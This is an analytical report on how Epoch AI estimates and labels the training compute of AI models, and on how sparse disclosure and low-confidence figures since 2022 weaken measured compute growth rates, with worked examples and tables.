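# Low-confidence training-compute estimates in AI model databases and what they do to measured growth

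## How training compute is estimated and labelled

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The similar-looking unit FLOP/s measures a chip's speed. Analysts write large totals in shorthand, so 3e23 means a 3 followed by 23 zeros. Models trained with more compute have generally performed better, so forecasters track it, and some regulatory frameworks now use thresholds in FLOP.

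Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of machine learning models from 1950 to the present, which is the nearest substitute for an official register of training compute, since none exists. *Records*, Epoch's guide to the database's fields, reports 3,731 models, of which 1,429 (38%) have a compute figure. Epoch fits its growth rates for AI training to those figures. Developers reported some of them directly. Epoch calculated the others from technical details that developers published or, where they published too little, from press reports and educated guesses. Leading developers have disclosed less since 2022, so the figures for the largest models now depend more on guesswork. How much this makes the growth rates less accurate depends first on how Epoch makes an estimate and what it means when it labels one "Confident".

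According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, each entry's compute figure includes the pretraining of any earlier model that the developer built into the new one. An instruction that multiplies and adds in one step counts as two FLOP. Epoch does not adjust for numerical precision, so a 16-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one, although modern chips perform 16-bit operations much faster.

### Fitting the growth rate

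Training compute varies enormously between models. Epoch AI estimates about 7e18 FLOP for the original Transformer, the 2017 model whose design most language models still follow, and 3e23 for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at roughly 5e26. On a linear chart one metre tall, with Grok 4 at the top, GPT-3 would sit about half a millimetre above the bottom and the Transformer would be invisible. Analysts therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which every factor of ten, or order of magnitude (OOM), takes up the same height.

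This scale has a second advantage. Something that multiplies by the same factor every year traces a straight line on it, so a growth rate becomes a slope. The model is

log₁₀(C) = a + b × t

where C is a model's training compute and t its release date in years. The fit picks the a and b that bring the line as close as possible to all the points at once, and the growth rate is 10 to the power b. A slope of 0.60 OOM a year means growth of 4x a year, and a slope of 0.70 means 5x.

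Two models are enough to show how a growth rate is calculated. Training compute rose from 3e23 FLOP for GPT-3 in May 2020 to an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023, a factor of 70. That is 1.85 orders of magnitude (OOM) in 2.8 years, or 0.66 OOM a year, which is about 4.6x a year. A real fit estimates the rate from dozens or hundreds of models, so that no single entry determines the result.

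Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty in the growth rate with a bootstrap. The analyst draws models at random from the dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. The analyst then fits the line again, records the slope, and repeats the process hundreds of times. The 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those slopes. When Epoch AI broke compute growth down into faster chips, more chips and longer training, it ran 500 resamples and got a median growth rate of 4.2x a year. The range it reported, 3.7x to 4.6x, runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so it is an 80% interval and a little narrower than a 90% interval from the same resamples would be.

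Growth estimates are much less certain when they are fitted to a short period. In its 2024 study of training compute, Epoch AI found that compute for notable models grew 4.1x a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. Models counted as notable if they met its criteria for state-of-the-art results, citations, historical importance or wide use, to which Epoch has since added training cost. When Epoch fitted only the models released after February 2022, the central estimate was similar, at 4.4x, but the interval ran from 1.5x to 11.8x. A few misplaced points at either end barely change the slope of a line fitted to fourteen years of data, but over little more than two years they can change it from slow growth to a tenfold rise every year. Epoch's more recent main estimate, for frontier language models since 2020, is roughly 5x a year, with an interval of 4x to 6x.

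The bootstrap varies which models are selected, but each selected model keeps its recorded compute value, whether OpenAI published that value or an Epoch analyst pieced it together from news stories. Neither study's description of the method includes any use of the confidence labels.

The overview to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines "frontier" models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they were released, while the field guide includes only the top five. The choice of cut-off has little effect on the measured growth rate. When Epoch tried every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 on data up to May 2024, the rate stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year.

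### Counting operations

Where the developer has published enough, Epoch prefers to count the operations directly. For the large language models that now dominate the frontier, the count reduces to a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the 6 in the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words in its training text. In the forward pass, the model processes each token using each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass then calculates how to change each parameter to reduce the error. It computes two sets of gradients in every layer, one for the layer's own parameters and one to pass back to the layer before it. Each set takes about as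 many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations, for a total of six. If the developer trained on the same data several times, the token count includes each repeat.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11 ≈ 3.15e23 FLOP

which matches the 3e23 that Epoch uses. An analyst needs just two numbers from the developer, and neither involves the hardware.

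The formula is a rule of thumb, and it overestimates the training compute of the original Transformer. Epoch counted that model's operations layer by layer and got 3.1e8 per token for a forward pass. Multiplying this by three, by 25,000 tokens per batch and by 300,000 batches gives 6.97e18 FLOP. With the 213 million parameters in the Transformer paper, the formula gives 9.6e18, which is nearly 40% too high. Most of the gap comes from the embedding layers, which contain some 60 million of the parameters but do no arithmetic, since they only look up a stored vector for each word. In a model the size of GPT-3, embeddings are a tiny share of the parameters, so they cause almost no error.

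Mixture-of-experts models can cause a larger error. Each token passes through only some of the model's parameters, and the formula has to use the number of these active parameters. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active ones, according to a table of models from Epoch AI, so using the total would overstate its training compute more than twentyfold. If a developer publishes only the total for such a model, there isn't enough information to use this method.

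### Working from the hardware

The other main method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical peak performance that a training run achieves. It is always well short of 100%, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips. Epoch treats 30–50% as typical for large runs.

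Epoch's own worked example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model from OpenAI. In a blog post OpenAI wrote that it had trained one version, iGPT-L, for "roughly 2500 V100-days", the V100 being an Nvidia chip. One V100-day is one such chip running for a day, so this single phrase covers both chips and time. The rest follows:

2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 1.25e14 FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 8.1e21 FLOP

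Only the chip-days and the type of chip came from OpenAI. The peak speed of 1.25e14 FLOP/s is Nvidia's specification for 16-bit arithmetic. OpenAI had not said which precision it used, and Epoch assumed 16-bit because a major corporation trained the model in 2020. Epoch also assumed a utilization of 0.3. A utilization of 0.5 would have raised the estimate to 1.35e22 FLOP.

The assumed numerical precision can affect an estimate more than the assumed utilization. For chips used in 2020 papers, Epoch calculated an average peak of 4.2e14 FLOP/s in 16-bit and 5.8e13 in 32-bit, a sevenfold difference. Utilization tends to vary less. Epoch's methods guide lists figures for real training runs, including about 25% for GPT-3, 39% for Google's GShard and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, so a wrong guess within that range would put the estimate off by a factor of about two.

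Estimating training compute often requires guesswork because Epoch's database lacks many of the inputs. Epoch has a parameter count for 64% of its models, the number of chips for 23% and the training time for 15%. It has utilization figures, on its preferred measure, for 63 of 3,731 models. These gaps are the main reason Epoch prefers to count operations when it can.

When a model is well documented, researchers can check the two methods against each other. Epoch uses Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, as an example. Meta reported 1,720,320 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which comes to 7.7e23 FLOP at 40% utilization. It also reported 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, which give 8.4e23 FLOP. The two results are 9% apart, and Epoch's entry of 8.1e23 lies between them. This agreement is good evidence that the methods work when developers supply the inputs, but much weaker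 evidence that they work when developers do not.

When details needed for an estimate are missing, Epoch tries to fill the gaps. For instance, it may assume that Google trained a model on the generation of its own chips that was current in the year the model came out. If there is little information about the hardware, architecture or data, Epoch falls back on inferring compute from the model's benchmark scores.

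A compute figure can be reported, derived or inferred. A reported figure is a total that the developer published. A derived estimate is one that an outsider calculated from details the developer published, as with Llama 2-70B. An inferred estimate rests on press reports, benchmark scores or assumed values, because the developer published too little for a calculation. The distinction between derived and inferred estimates is not always clear. ImageGPT counts as derived because the chip-days came from OpenAI, but two of its inputs were assumptions. Epoch does not sort its entries under these names, but it has a field for the estimation method, with values such as "Hardware" and "Operation counting", and free-text notes that often set out the calculation.

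### The three confidence labels

Most users see a confidence label. Each of Epoch's three main labels means that its analysts are 90% confident that the true value is within a certain factor of the recorded one, in either direction.

| Label | 90% range | What usually puts an entry there | Range around a recorded 1e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within about 3x (0.5 OOM) | The developer reported the value or every input to it, or left only a small gap such as utilization | 3.3e24 to 3e25 |
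| Likely | within 10x (1 OOM) | An important detail is ambiguous | 1e24 to 1e26 |
| Speculative | within about 31x (1.5 OOM) | Nearly all the key inputs are plausible guesses | 3.2e23 to 3.1e26 |

The range for a Speculative entry spans a factor of 1,000, which is more than four years of growth at 5x a year. Even the range for a Confident entry spans a factor of ten, or about 17 months of growth.

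Epoch's staff choose a label by asking which inputs they had to assume and how far off the estimate could be as a result. If the only unknown is utilization, somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5, the estimate cannot change by a factor of three, so the entry stays Confident. MedBERT, a medical language model, is labelled Likely. It is known to have been trained for a week on a single V100, but its developers did not report the numerical precision or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units, and those two omissions could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch's own example of a Speculative entry is GPT-4. OpenAI published neither its architecture nor its hardware, so Epoch roughly inferred the training time and hardware from secondhand reporting.

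GPT-4's label has changed, however. In the table that gives Llama 4 Maverick's parameters, which includes models released as late as June 2026, Epoch lists GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP and marks it Likely. Either the analysts have become more confident in the estimate or the documentation is out of date. If the earlier two-model calculation holds GPT-3's estimate fixed and varies GPT-4's across the range its label allows, growth between the two could have been anywhere from 2x to a little over 10x a year under Likely, and from 1.3x to 16x under Speculative. Many informal arguments about the pace of AI compare one flagship model with the next, and all of this uncertainty applies to them.

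Two features of the labels easily mislead people who download the data.

The Confident label describes how precise Epoch thinks a compute figure is, regardless of whether the developer reported it. Llama 2-70B is labelled Confident, for example, although Epoch calculated its compute. Counting Confident entries therefore overstates how many developers still publish their compute, because the count includes derived estimates that Epoch considers precise.

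Epoch applies one confidence label to three fields together (training compute, parameters and dataset size). The most uncertain field determines the label, and blank fields are ignored. A developer might publish its exact compute but say nothing precise about its data. If Epoch then enters a rough guess for the dataset size, the entry gets a lower label even though its compute figure is sound. Epoch says compute is typically the most uncertain of the three, so when an entry has a compute figure, the label is usually a fair guide to it. Readers can't tell whether this holds for a particular entry without checking its notes.

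Many models in Epoch's database have a confidence status but no compute figure. The confidence column is filled in for 3,535 models and the compute column for only 1,429, so this is true of at least 2,106 models. (Some of these statuses are "Unknown" or "Unverified", which Epoch uses alongside its three main labels.) Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is labelled Confident, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is labelled Likely, but the compute field is blank for both. A count of labels among recent models could therefore make their compute estimates seem reliable even where no estimates exist. Entries without a compute figure should be excluded before the labels are counted.

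### The redefinition of June 2024

Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates the numerical ranges to 19 June 2024, when Epoch launched the database on a new page and redefined the confidence field in terms of 90% intervals. The labels previously had the same names but no numbers. Under the earlier manual, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, an entry was Confident if the authors or other relevant sources had reported all the inputs and Epoch had made no significant assumptions. It was Likely if Epoch had assumed some inputs but had most of the key information and could easily compare the model with similar ones. It was Speculative if the estimate used "multiple assumptions which could be wrong".

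The old rules labelled an estimate by how many assumptions the analyst had made, while the new ones label it by how much those assumptions could change the result. The two often give the same label, but not always. An estimate with three small assumptions that could together change it by a factor of five fits the old description of Speculative but is Likely under the new ranges. The new rules can also lower an estimate's confidence label, since a single assumption about an unreported training time might throw the estimate off by a factor of twenty.

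This makes it risky to compare an old copy of the database with a current one. If the share of Speculative entries differs between them, part of the difference may reflect the new definition rather than a change in how much developers disclose. The changelog contains no mention of a review of existing entries, so a label that an analyst assigned in 2023 may still follow the old rules, or someone may have updated it without recording the change. Comparing release years within one current copy is safer but still imperfect, because older models are the most likely to have labels from before the change.

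Epoch AI puts a small question mark on every model labelled Speculative in its interactive graph, to warn readers against treating the value as precise. A Speculative estimate may be based on partial information about hardware, a set of benchmark scores, a leak, or a vague official statement, such as one that mentions "months" of training or "trillions" of data points. Grok 4, the largest run on record, is labelled Speculative. The bottom of its 90% range, about 1.6e25 FLOP, is below the central estimate for GPT-4, a model more than two years older.

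Entries labelled "Likely" have no question mark, even though their compute estimates can be off by a factor of ten. Models for which Epoch has no estimate to plot do not appear on the graph.

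## How much of the frontier record is still reported

Epoch AI's database began as the dataset for a single paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. In it, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) fitted growth rates to training-compute figures for 123 milestone systems dating from 1952 to early 2022. They expected most of their estimates to be right within a factor of about two, a tighter range than the factor of three for Epoch's highest-confidence label today.

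Such accuracy was plausible because large developers often published enough for an outsider to calculate a model's training compute. OpenAI gave the total for GPT-3 in its paper. Google reported that PaLM, its largest language model of 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens then gives 2.5e24 FLOP.

Even when disclosure was good, estimates of growth at the frontier were imprecise. Sevilla and colleagues put 16 systems in a separate large-scale group, which began with the Go-playing program AlphaGo in late 2015. Compute in that group doubled every 9.9 months, with an interval from 7.7 to 17.1 months, or growth of 1.6x to 2.9x a year. It seemed to grow more slowly than in ordinary models, but they said this might be noise. There have never been many models at the frontier, which limits the precision of the estimate however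 much developers disclose.

### A count by release year

One could check whether confirmed figures have declined since then by counting each year's frontier models by confidence label, by estimation method and by whether they have an estimate at all. There appears to be no published series of this kind, although Epoch's downloadable file has the columns needed to make one. Malik (2026) profiled the file for a university course in March 2026, in *CPSC 573 Final Project*, and found entries in the estimation-method column for 1,438 of 3,237 models. But the profile counts each column separately and does not break the labels or methods down by year.

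A partial count is possible from a list that Epoch AI keeps of models it believes took at least 1e25 FLOP to train, about half of its estimate for GPT-4. Epoch's staff reviewed recent releases from seven developers known to have enough hardware, then searched benchmark leaderboards for strong models from anyone else. The list has 33 models and stops around the middle of 2025. Epoch marks each one as high-precision, low-precision or speculative, a different scale from the database's three labels. Sorted by the year in which the developer released or announced the model, the list looks like this:

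| Year | Models | High-precision figure | Low-precision figure | Speculative figure | No figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 17 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 2025, to May | 12 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The share of models with high-precision figures barely changes, going from 25% in 2023 to 29% in 2024 and back to 25% in early 2025. Among the other models, low-precision figures become less common and blanks more common. Every model from 2023 has a figure of some kind, but five of the twelve from early 2025 have none. The counts are small, so reclassifying one model from 2025 would shift that year's shares by eight percentage points.

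Confirmed compute figures have become less common since 2022, but the main decline among the very largest models came early, between PaLM in April 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Since then, well-documented models have kept appearing at about the same rate relative to undocumented ones, while Epoch has started making fewer guesses about the undocumented ones.

### What a precise figure rests on

A number can be marked high-precision or labelled Confident even if the developer never reported it. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of large training runs that appears to be a copy of Epoch's own data from early 2025, has notes on where each number came from. It lists 20 models at or above 1e25 FLOP. Developers stated the total for two of them, Inflection AI in its announcement of Inflection-2 and Meta in the Llama 3.1 405B paper. For two more, developers published figures that can be used in the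 formula. Nvidia gave 340 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens for Nemotron-4 340B. For its Metabrain model, Saudi Aramco gave 250 billion parameters and "seven trillion data points", which the analysts read as tokens.

The other sixteen are at least partly inferred. Six rest on benchmark scores alone. For Mistral Large, the analysts started from a press report that the French developer Mistral AI spent less than 20 million euros on the model, and divided that figure by a cloud company's hourly price for chips. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the training compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4e24 FLOP if Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is right. But that would mean Inflection-2.5 took less compute than its weaker predecessor, Inflection-2, so the analysts entered 1e25 instead.

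Of the same 20 models, five are labeled Confident, five Likely, eight Speculative and two Unknown. Only two of the five Confident entries are reported figures. Two of the others are estimates for xAI's Grok-2 and Grok-3. The analysts estimated Grok-3's compute from the size of its training cluster (100,000 H100 chips), an approximate training time, and xAI's remark that Grok-3 took around 15 times as much compute as Grok-2. They based the Grok-2 estimate on xAI's comparisons with Grok-3 and with GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI has never published.

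Some of the precision labels are hard to defend. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for Doubao-pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, as high-precision, based on parameter count and dataset size. *Compute-intensive models* labels the same figure, 2.5e25 FLOP, as Speculative because of where those inputs came from. According to its notes, the parameter count of 500 billion comes from a post on a Chinese investor site. For the dataset size, the analysts started from a claim that ByteDance held about 500 terabytes of training data and used about 10% of it, then converted that 10% to tokens at an assumed number of tokens per gigabyte.

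GLM-4, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, has a similar problem. Zhipu published the token count, ten trillion, but the analyst who wrote the notes found no parameter count and used an unsourced outside guess of 200 billion. If both models move out of the high-precision column, its 2024 count falls from five to three out of 17.

GPT-4's label, by contrast, suggests more uncertainty than its compute interval does. The notes give a 90% interval of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP. Both ends are within a factor of three of the central estimate, which would qualify as Confident under Epoch's current ranges, but the label in this copy is Speculative. The dataset size may be the reason, because Epoch's label follows the least certain of an entry's three main fields and the notes call the GPT-4 token count speculative. Or the interval may assume that the secondhand reports behind it are roughly true, while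 the label allows for them being wrong. Either way, widening GPT-4's error bar to match its label would add uncertainty that Epoch's own calculation does not contain.

### The largest models

The next table covers record-size training runs and leading closed models. Cells are empty where Epoch has no figure. The labels for GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4 come from the list of models above 1e25 FLOP. The labels for GPT-3 and PaLM are the ones Epoch's rules imply for models with published inputs.

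| Model | Developer and date | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Label or mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 3.1e23 | Reported | Confident, by the rules |
| PaLM | Google, 2022 | 2.5e24 | Derived from parameters and tokens | Confident, by the rules |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1e25 | Inferred from secondhand reports about chips and training time | Speculative, later Likely |
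| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind, December 2023 | 5.0e25 | Inferred from benchmark scores and guesses about hardware | Speculative |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, July 2024 | 3.8e25 | Reported | Confident |
| Grok-3 | xAI, February 2025 | 4.6e26 | Partly derived from chips and time, partly inferred | Confident |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI, February 2025 | 6.4e25 | Inferred from benchmark scores | Low-precision |
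| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind, March 2025 | | | Speculative |
| o3 | OpenAI, April 2025 | | | Speculative |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, May 2025 | 1.5e26 | Inferred from the likely size of related models | Speculative |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | 5e26 | Inferred | Speculative |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI, 2026 | | | Likely |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, June 2026 | | | Confident |

Among these models, the record passes from GPT-3 to PaLM, then to GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Grok-3 and Grok 4. PaLM is the last record-holder whose developer published both numbers used in the formula. Llama 3.1 405B is by far the best documented of the later models, but it never held the record, because Epoch's compute estimate for Gemini Ultra is about 30% higher.

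Grok-3's training-compute figure is hard to classify as either reported or guessed. xAI said a good deal about the cluster and made comparisons with other models, and Epoch considers the resulting estimate accurate within a factor of three. But outsiders cannot reproduce the estimate from a technical paper, as they could with PaLM.

The entry for Claude Opus 4 is based on little evidence. Epoch AI reasons that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier and smaller model, probably took 1e25 to 4e25 FLOP to train. It considers Opus 4 almost certainly trained on a larger scale, and possibly comparable to GPT-4.5 or Grok-3. From this, Epoch estimates a probable range of 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP and records 1.5e26. Epoch also had to infer the Claude 3.5 Sonnet range, using benchmark scores and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

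### Why guesses gave way to blanks

OpenAI stopped publishing the details needed to calculate training compute when it released GPT-4, but Epoch AI's list has a compute figure for every model before 2024. In between, Epoch filled many of the gaps by estimating compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, its analysts fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models with known compute. They then read off the compute implied by a closed model's score and took the median across the available benchmarks. Because newer models get better scores from the same compute, they fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

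To check the method, the analysts removed models with known compute one at a time and estimated each from the others. The average error was a factor of 2.2 (90% range 1.1 to 5.0), which is respectable for a method that uses no information about the training run. For Llama 3 405B, the method gave 2.6e25 FLOP against a true 3.8e25. It did much worse on DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, with 4.6e24 against a true 1.0e24. The check can only cover models whose developers disclosed their compute, and closed models may turn compute into benchmark scores more or less efficiently than those do.

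The method did not work for some later models. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early reasoning model, which spends extra computation working through a problem before it answers. This raises its scores without extra training compute, so the old curves no longer apply, and Epoch did not try to use them for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch also declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro this way, because it came out later than the models behind the curves and general progress in training methods would have pushed the estimate too high. OpenAI's video generator Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo models have no standard benchmarks. Epoch included them because users preferred their output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly under 1e25 FLOP to train, and because both developers have more computing resources than Meta.

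Epoch can still say that such a model probably passed 1e25 FLOP. It believes another 22 models fall below that threshold but cannot confidently rule them out. These judgments may be enough for a regulator, but calculating a growth rate requires a numerical compute estimate for each model.

### The closed models of 2026

The only audit to cover this year's closed models is a single-author preprint, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026). Costa set out to forecast AI capabilities from training compute but found that too few models had both a compute estimate and a measured capability. The audit covers 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight (anyone can download the trained model). Its compute figures come from Epoch, from a series that Our World in Data republishes, and from release reports, all as of 12 August 2026.

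All 35 open-weight systems in the sample have a compute estimate. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have none, including every one released in 2026.

That is a missing share of 70% for closed models, but this sample cannot establish the share for closed models in general. Costa, who calls it an audit sample rather than a census, chose systems partly for their historical or current importance and partly because the planned analysis needed them. That analysis relied on measurements from METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. METR has measured 26 of the systems, all closed, and only seven of those have a compute estimate. The other 19 are all the closed systems in the sample that lack one. The sample therefore leans towards prominent models that outsiders have examined closely, and even these often have no compute figure. It shows where Epoch and others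 have been willing to enter a number, but it is not an independent check on Epoch because so many of the figures are Epoch's own.

Every open-weight model has a compute estimate, but it may not be a good one. Released weights show how many parameters a model has, but not how much data the developer trained it on. For example, Mistral Large 2 is known to have 123 billion parameters. According to *Compute-intensive models*, the analysts still had to guess its compute from the cluster that Mistral AI may have used, the likely increase over the previous model and one benchmark score. They labelled the result "Likely".

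Costa's finding fits other evidence on disclosure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey that uses a copy of Epoch's data from 12 February 2026, reports that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. OpenAI and Google accounted for 31 of the 95 notable models that Epoch recorded for 2025. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, fell from an average of 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with compute among the most opaque topics. That average covers many topics and can fall for reasons unrelated to compute, so it is weaker evidence here than the specific omissions the AI Index reports.

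Stanford HAI attributes the flattening of reported parameter counts partly to missing data, but treats the rise in training compute as clear because compute can be estimated independently. This seems overconfident, because Epoch's two main methods need details that these developers withhold. Without those details, an independent estimate has to come from press reports, executives' remarks or benchmark scores, and benchmark scores no longer work for the leading reasoning models.

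According to the survey, its comparison of American and Chinese models "cannot be fully substantiated" for recent years because American developers have not directly reported their models' training compute. This is slightly too broad, since Meta reported the total for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, but it describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google well.

### Models that drop out of the count

Missing compute figures also make the decline harder to measure. Epoch identifies frontier models by their rank in training compute, so a model without an estimate cannot count as one, however capable it is and whether the cut-off is the top five or the top ten. The next-largest model with a figure takes its place, and the set of frontier models looks complete. Models without estimates are also missing from Epoch's interactive graph of training compute.

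Counting only models with compute figures can make the record appear to improve while it gets worse. In Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP, the share of these models with less than high precision falls from 75% in 2023 (three of four) to 64% in 2024 (nine of 14) and 57% in early 2025 (four of seven). If models without figures are also counted as less than high precision, the shares are 75%, 71% and 75%. The apparent improvement comes entirely from leaving those models out.

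The share of models with a compute figure has also fallen across the wider database. It was 43% in Malik's March 2026 copy (1,379 of 3,237 models) and is 38% in the larger version that Epoch AI's field guide describes, which has 494 more models but only 50 more compute figures. Most of the added models are probably minor ones whose compute nobody has tried hard to estimate, and Epoch may have removed some figures while adding others, so the comparison is weak evidence about the frontier. But growth in the number of models recorded is a poor guide to growth in the evidence on compute.

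Missing values matter most at the top of the range. The highest value in Malik's copy of the database was 5e26 FLOP, for Grok 4. The compute fields for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 are blank, so readers can't tell from the database whether either model used more.

Epoch AI has dealt with undisclosed training details more openly in some places than in others. *Tracking large-scale AI models*, which analyzes 81 models trained with more than 1e23 FLOP, also shows a separate group of "unconfirmed" models that have no public training details but might have passed the threshold. This let readers check whether including the missing models changed the breakdown of large models by domain, which stayed broadly similar. A growth rate is harder to check this way because it depends on how large the missing models are.

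## The case that the growth estimate still holds, and the case that it does not

Even with a lot of bad data, the estimated growth rate can be roughly right if analysts guess too high about as often as too low and the missing models resemble the recorded ones. Epoch AI still publishes a rate of about 5x a year, and the main argument for it is that many different fits give similar answers. Sceptics can accept that rate for the whole period since 2010, or even since 2020, and still doubt that anyone has measured growth since the leading developers stopped publishing details. Most of their evidence comes from Epoch's own caveats and appendices, so the disagreement is largely about how much those caveats matter.

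### Many fits, similar answers

Epoch AI's May 2024 study gives the most detailed support for the rate. It had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in Epoch's 2022 paper. Epoch fitted lines to several groups of models and calculated the intervals from bootstrap resamples, using 1,000 resamples for each comparison of alternative fits.

| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | Interval |
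|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Frontier models (top ten at release) | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Frontier models, after a slowdown | from about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Top ten language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| OpenAI's largest models | from August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | from July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |
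| Meta's largest models | from July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x |

Every central estimate except Meta's is between 4x and 5.5x, and Epoch summed up the recent trend as 4–5x a year. Changing the cut-off for frontier models from the top five to the top twenty barely moved the rate, and none of those intervals went below 4.7x or above 6x. (Epoch is not consistent about what some of the intervals mean. It gives the one for top language models as a 90% interval in the text and as an 80% interval in its summary table.)

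The agreement among the seven growth rates is weaker evidence than seven independent measurements would be, because the groups overlap. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra are both in the first four groups, and each is also in its own developer's group. If Epoch's compute estimates for both models are too high, six of the seven growth rates are also too high.

Compute for notable language models as a whole grew much faster than in the other groups, at 9.5x a year from June 2017, with an interval of 7.4x to 12.2x. Epoch attributes this to language models starting small and catching up with the rest of the field. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to about 5x a year around the middle of 2020, close to the release of GPT-3. Epoch says the evidence would also fit growth of up to 7x after that point.

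Growth at the frontier as a whole slowed earlier. Epoch compared a straight line with one that bends once, using the Bayesian information criterion, a score based on closeness of fit and number of parameters. The bent line scored better in every resample. Epoch estimated that the bend came at the start of 2018, give or take a year or so, and that growth after it was 4.2x a year. It suggested that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware available, so developers could scale up quickly, but that past about 1e22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. Epoch said it was not confident in this explanation.

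Defenders of the trend can accept the slowdown, since 4.2x a year is still within the 4–5x range. They can also cite a check in which Epoch AI multiplied chip speed, number of chips and training time for the frontier models that had all three recorded, instead of starting from the compute column. A line fitted to the results showed growth of 4.27x a year, compared with 4.17x for recorded compute.

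This check is weaker than it looks, because Epoch had already multiplied the same three numbers, along with utilization, when it estimated a model's compute from its hardware. For those models, the two series were bound to agree. The exercise also suggests how much missing data can matter. Fitted separately, chip speed grew 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and training time 1.53x. Those rates multiply to only about 3.6x, and Epoch attributes the shortfall to each variable being missing for different models.

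Newer data have not changed the estimate much. Epoch AI later fitted 428 notable models released up to September 2025 and got 4.7x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. (The headline on the same page says 4.4x.) The most recent figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated in November 2026), is 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Over the whole period, the trend among the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold, so an error of a factor of three in a single entry is small by comparison.

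But a recent update may not include recent evidence. Costa's audit found no compute figure for any of the closed systems from 2026 that it examined, and models without a figure cannot affect the fit.

The AI Index expresses similar confidence and states that outsiders can estimate compute independently. Its chapter on model size and compute, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), reports that training compute has continued to rise. That is expected, given how much hardware the industry has installed. But the claim covers only the direction of change, since compute would also have risen if growth had slowed from 5x a year to 2x.

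### Predicting GPT-4 from GPT-3

Epoch AI also tested the trend by extrapolating from GPT-3 (3e23 FLOP, May 2020) at 4x and 5x a year. It compared the results with its estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, then the two largest models with compute estimates. It called this retrodiction, meaning the prediction of something that has already happened.

The last two rows of the table below apply the same arithmetic to growth rates that Epoch fitted only to models released before or around the same time as GPT-3.

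| | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate | 2e25 | 5e25 |
| GPT-3 plus 4x a year | 1e25 | 4e25 |
| GPT-3 plus 5x a year | 3e25 | 8e25 |
| GPT-3 plus 3.2x a year (notable models to June 2020) | 8e24 | 2e25 |
| GPT-3 plus 6.9x a year (frontier models to June 2020) | 7e25 | 3e26 |

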